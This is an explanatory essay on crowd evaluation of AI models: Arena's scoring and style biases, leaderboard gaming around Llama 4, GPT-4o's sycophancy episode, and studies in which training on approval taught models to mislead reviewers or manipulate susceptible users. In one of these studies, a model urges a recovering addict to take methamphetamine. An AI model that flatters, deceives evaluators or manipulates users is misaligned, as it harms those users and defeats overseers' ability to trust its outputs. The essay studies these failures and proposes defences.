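Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so people can't judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. The site also picks the two models, which makes it harder for a company's supporters to vote for its model repeatedly. Even so, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found that rankings of this kind are highly vulnerable to manipulation.

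Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. If two AI models have scores R_A and R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between the scores. If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or about 64%, of votes. That share rises to about 76% with a 200-point lead and about 91% with a 400-point lead. Arena chooses the scores that best fit all the recorded votes, so it can compare models that were never paired, as long as they are linked through other opponents. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula predicts A will beat C 76% of the time.

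The leading models' scores are now very close. In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had 1507 points, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505, and the other models in the top ten had at least 1492, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026). A model with a 15-point lead over another wins about 52% of the votes between them, so even a slight preference for one model's style could reorder the top ten.

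The scores are also purely relative. If both answers contain the same false claim, a vote for either one provides no information about the error. The "both are bad" button helps only if the voter notices the error.

### What voters notice

In *Chatbot Arena*, Arena's founders (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) checked a random sample of votes against more careful judgements. They took votes comparing GPT-4 Turbo with one of two weaker models and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the same answers blind, using a search engine to check the facts. The students spent three to five minutes on each comparison. Voters agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time. The students agreed with one another 79% of the time for one pair of models and 90% for the other.

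Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. In comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, the voters favored the right model but gave it too little credit for accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the comparisons judged by voters, but 87% and 89% of those judged by the two students. On Arena's scale, this is a lead of about 250 points with the voters and 330 to 370 with the students.

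Surge AI was much more critical after it examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer had made up a quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells human evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free ones are bad. Its sample may also have included models that were closer to each other in quality than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 are, which would make honest raters disagree more often.

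*Style Over Substance* (2025) supports part of the criticism. Wu and Aji compared how crowd workers, experts and AI judges rated deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities significantly improved the AI judges' evaluations but not the crowd's, perhaps because asking people about accuracy doesn't help them recognise an error if they don't look up the facts.

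Arena has tried to correct for style since 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add terms to the Bradley-Terry model for differences in length, headings, bold text and lists. The term for length is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

The difference in length between two answers, divided by their combined length, is only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The fitting process then estimates how much each difference in style affects votes and removes that effect from the models' scores. Length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

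Tone also affects how people vote. When Arena classified answers by sentiment, very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the same advantage as a 100-point lead. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is because some people ask for insults, with requests like "Roast me".

These corrections come from observing votes rather than from experiments, so they can adjust scores too much or too little. A long answer might be better because it explains its reasoning, and the correction could then take away points the model deserved. The corrections also cover only features that somebody has thought to measure. A model that no longer gains from emojis might still gain from a confident tone or from impressive citations that voters don't open.

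### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised the second-place Arena score of an "experimental" version of its Maverick model. Meta had tuned this version for conversation and released a different one for download. According to Surge AI, the experimental version responded to "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis but no direct answer. The downloadable version ranked 32nd after voters had tried it. The experimental version also lost places when Arena corrected for tone and emojis.

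In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena in the month before the release. They accused Arena of letting a few favoured companies test many versions and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which also submits models to Arena.

Publishing the best of many scores can inflate a ranking through luck alone. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. In their simulation, a company could gain up to about 100 points by testing many versions.

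Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as Arena's system had room for, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It added that the two identical models' scores were within each other's margins of error, and that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores would vary. Arena estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to nothing as new votes came in.

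Arena seems to be right about luck. If every score has a margin of error of 20 points, the highest score among 27 identical models will be about 20 points too high on average. With a margin of five points, typical of the top models now, it will be only about five points too high.

But a company's private versions normally differ, in ways that may include answer length, tone and willingness to disagree. The version voters like best therefore doesn't lead by luck, and new votes will confirm its lead. Arena wrote that any significant gain "has to come from substantial model improvements". That is true only if whatever voters prefer counts as an improvement, and the experimental Maverick is a good reason to doubt that it does.

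Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer could gain by training on Arena's data. They trained three copies of a small model on data that was 0%, 30% or 70% from Arena. On 500 difficult requests taken from Arena, the copies beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

Arena objected that an AI judge had decided these contests, so they didn't show what human voters would prefer. The objection is fair, although rankings on this set of requests have closely matched Arena's own. The flat exam scores aren't surprising, since this kind of training adds little knowledge. Still, if a model's win rate can double while its exam score barely changes, a jump in the rankings is weak evidence that the model knows more.

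Singh and colleagues recommended limiting private versions, for example to three at a time, and publishing every score. Arena promised a smaller change. If a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, Arena will mark the model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. Publishing every score would have revealed Meta's search, but Meta could still have tuned a model to please voters.

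### Where Arena stands now

Arena now earns its money by evaluating models for companies, some of which also compete on its public leaderboard, so it has a reason not to upset them. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that annualised revenue from these evaluations had reached $100 million by June 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion that October.

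Arena's crowd has lasted much better than Stack Overflow's. Arena counts more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million total votes. Free access to leading models gives people a selfish reason to come, and voting takes one click. At three minutes per comparison, the minimum for Berkeley's students, those votes would have taken about four million hours, but most voters presumably spent far less time.

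Arena has also started to rely less on votes. Arena says it ranks AI agents by signs such as whether they complete a task, how well they recover from errors and what users say to them. In October 2026 it introduced an Alignment Index, meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use.

### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

Unlike Arena's voters, who know they are judging a model, ChatGPT's users are usually just trying to get something done, but OpenAI also learns from their reactions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how this went wrong with GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time.

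OpenAI trains the model with several reward signals, which score its answers for things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't say how much weight each signal had, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

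A modest change in weights could have a large effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval counts for 10% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training favours the flattering answer once user approval counts for more than a third of the total.

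The updated model praised almost any idea that users described and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI adds that the model fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's own specification for its models has a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI therefore knew that it wanted its models to avoid sycophancy, but it hadn't made sure that the training rewarded this.

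OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. The update did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Safety tests focused on harm caused by malicious users. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

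OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Users rewarded the fault and exposed it

Many users complained before the withdrawal, so the public whose approval had encouraged the flattery also helped to expose it. OpenAI was also watching internal signals and deserves some of the credit for acting quickly.

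The two kinds of feedback came from different situations. Users who click thumbs-up are usually reacting to one answer to their own question, and it's pleasant to hear that your business plan is brilliant. People who read other users' conversations on social media can see that ChatGPT gives everyone the same praise, and they can judge it more coolly because it isn't about them.

A small minority of observant users can also raise an alarm by complaining, even when most people are content, as long as somebody reads the complaints and takes them seriously. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so if one in 10,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 50,000 complaints, but the same people would have hardly changed the average rating.

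The flattery was blatant, however. A model that agreed with people only slightly too often might produce no screenshots worth sharing, and its approval ratings would still look good.

### What experiments add

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the GPT-4o episode can't prove that training on approval caused the sycophancy. Controlled experiments give stronger evidence, although the best-known ones used models that are now old.

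Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to win human approval on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. Training made people more likely to approve the answers, but it didn't make the answers more accurate. Although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

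In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, a few of whom would approve of manipulative or harmful answers. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. In one conversation, a model told a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

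A volunteer crowd would have difficulty discovering this by using the system. If 2% of people are susceptible, a group of 50 volunteers would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible person. A group of 1,000 would include about 20, but those 20 would be the ones who gave the harmful answers good ratings. Reviewers would have a better chance of discovering the problem if they read other people's conversations, as the critics of GPT-4o did.

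*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers about personal conflicts left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet participants rated these answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. Their approval was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the answers, even though they knew more about the conflicts than anyone else.

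In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. The study measured changes in opinion rather than approval, but its results are a warning about any AI system that can argue with its own reviewers, as the secret accounts on Reddit did.

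### Why more reviewers may not help

These results fit a general argument against using a crowd's approval as a training target:

1. People who can't check an answer judge it by visible signs of quality, such as length, confidence and apparent sources.
2. An answer can have these signs without being accurate.
3. Training on approval favours whatever produces the signs, whether or not the answer is accurate.
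4. Adding reviewers who rely on the same signs measures approval more precisely, but brings it no closer to accuracy.

The Arena studies are good evidence for the first two claims. Raters also relied on visible signs when they judged Wikipedia hoaxes, mistaking long ones for genuine articles.

The third claim is the least certain, because a system can also win approval by becoming more accurate. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and reviewers approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is 65%. If the model makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that reviewers approve 64% of them, its approval rate rises to 77%. Raising its accuracy from 50% to 74% instead would produce the same increase. A reward based on approval would be the same in both cases, so training will tend to favour whichever change is easier to learn.

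On simple questions, being accurate may well be the easier way to win approval. If reviewers catch nearly every error, a model has little to gain from sounding convincing, and approval is a good target. The danger grows as questions get harder for reviewers, which is where developers most want help with oversight. It also doesn't take many biased ratings to start the process. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biasing less than 1% of the data was enough to give a reward model a significant preference for certain formats. Developers can also select for approval without further training. For example, X's AI note writer discards drafts that raters would probably dislike.

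The same figures illustrate the fourth claim. A larger crowd accepts fewer wrong answers before the training but more afterwards. When each reviewer accepts 40% of wrong answers, a majority vote of 11 independent reviewers accepts a wrong answer about 25% of the time, and a vote of 101 does so about 2% of the time. If training raises the individual rate to 64%, the vote of 11 accepts a wrong answer 83% of the time, and the vote of 101 does so more than 99% of the time.

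A more varied crowd would help if its members had different weaknesses, as the left and the right do on Community Notes. But both sides may like long, confident answers, and a chatbot can flatter each user separately. It might tell a conservative and a socialist that each understands economics unusually well, and get a thumbs-up from both. Bridging works on Community Notes because both sides rate the same text. If each side rated a different answer written to please that side, bridging would give a false impression of agreement.

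### Keeping the crowd's judgement useful

Developers could keep some reviewers out of training and use them only to test the result. This would reveal whether a system had learned the quirks of particular raters, but it would miss a weakness that nearly everyone shares. The users who tried OpenAI's update before its launch were reviewing a finished candidate, and they liked it too.

The separation also tends to break down over time. If a developer tests 27 versions on the reserved group and releases the group's favourite, it selects for that group's approval even though no ratings enter the training data. The developer could limit this by consulting the group only once or twice per release.

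Reserved reviewers would be more useful if they had more time and access to sources than the raters used in training. They would also need the power to stop a release. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed something odd, but the company overruled them. It has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

Another remedy is to ask people for a verdict later, when they know how things turned out. A programmer could report whether the code still worked after a month. In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people soon regret. But people can stay satisfied for reasons other than good results. Some users grieved when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, and Cheng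 and colleagues' participants wanted to return to the model that had flattered them. It would be safer to rely on results that somebody else can check, such as whether a forecast came true, than on satisfaction.

Delayed verdicts also arrive too late to stop an update that reaches hundreds of millions of people in two days, although they could still improve the next one. People badly harmed by the advice may have stopped using the product before anyone asks them.

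AI critics could help reviewers find errors they would otherwise miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic on code in which contractors had planted bugs, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. But AI judges, like people, can be swayed by style. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer (2025) found that they put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. Williams and colleagues used AI judges to filter out manipulative answers during training, which worked in some cases, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation.

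A critic is probably safest when it gives reviewers evidence they can check, such as a failed test or a passage that contradicts the answer, instead of a verdict. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers trusted verdicts too readily. A critic should also not be rewarded for persuading reviewers, because it would then have the same incentive to win approval as the system it criticises.

To test whether any of these remedies is working, a developer could mix answers with known mistakes into the reviewers' normal work and count how many they catch. This measures accuracy directly, which no number of votes can do. It would also identify reviewers who approve everything, though only roughly at first, because someone who catches 6 out of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

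The planted errors have to be as convincing as the real ones. Reviewers might catch most mistakes inserted by hand and still miss those of a model trained for months on their approval. Developers should therefore take many of the test cases from the trained model's own wrong answers to questions whose correct answers they already know, and repeat the test after each round of training. If approval rises while reviewers catch fewer of the known errors, developers have good reason to stop training on that approval.
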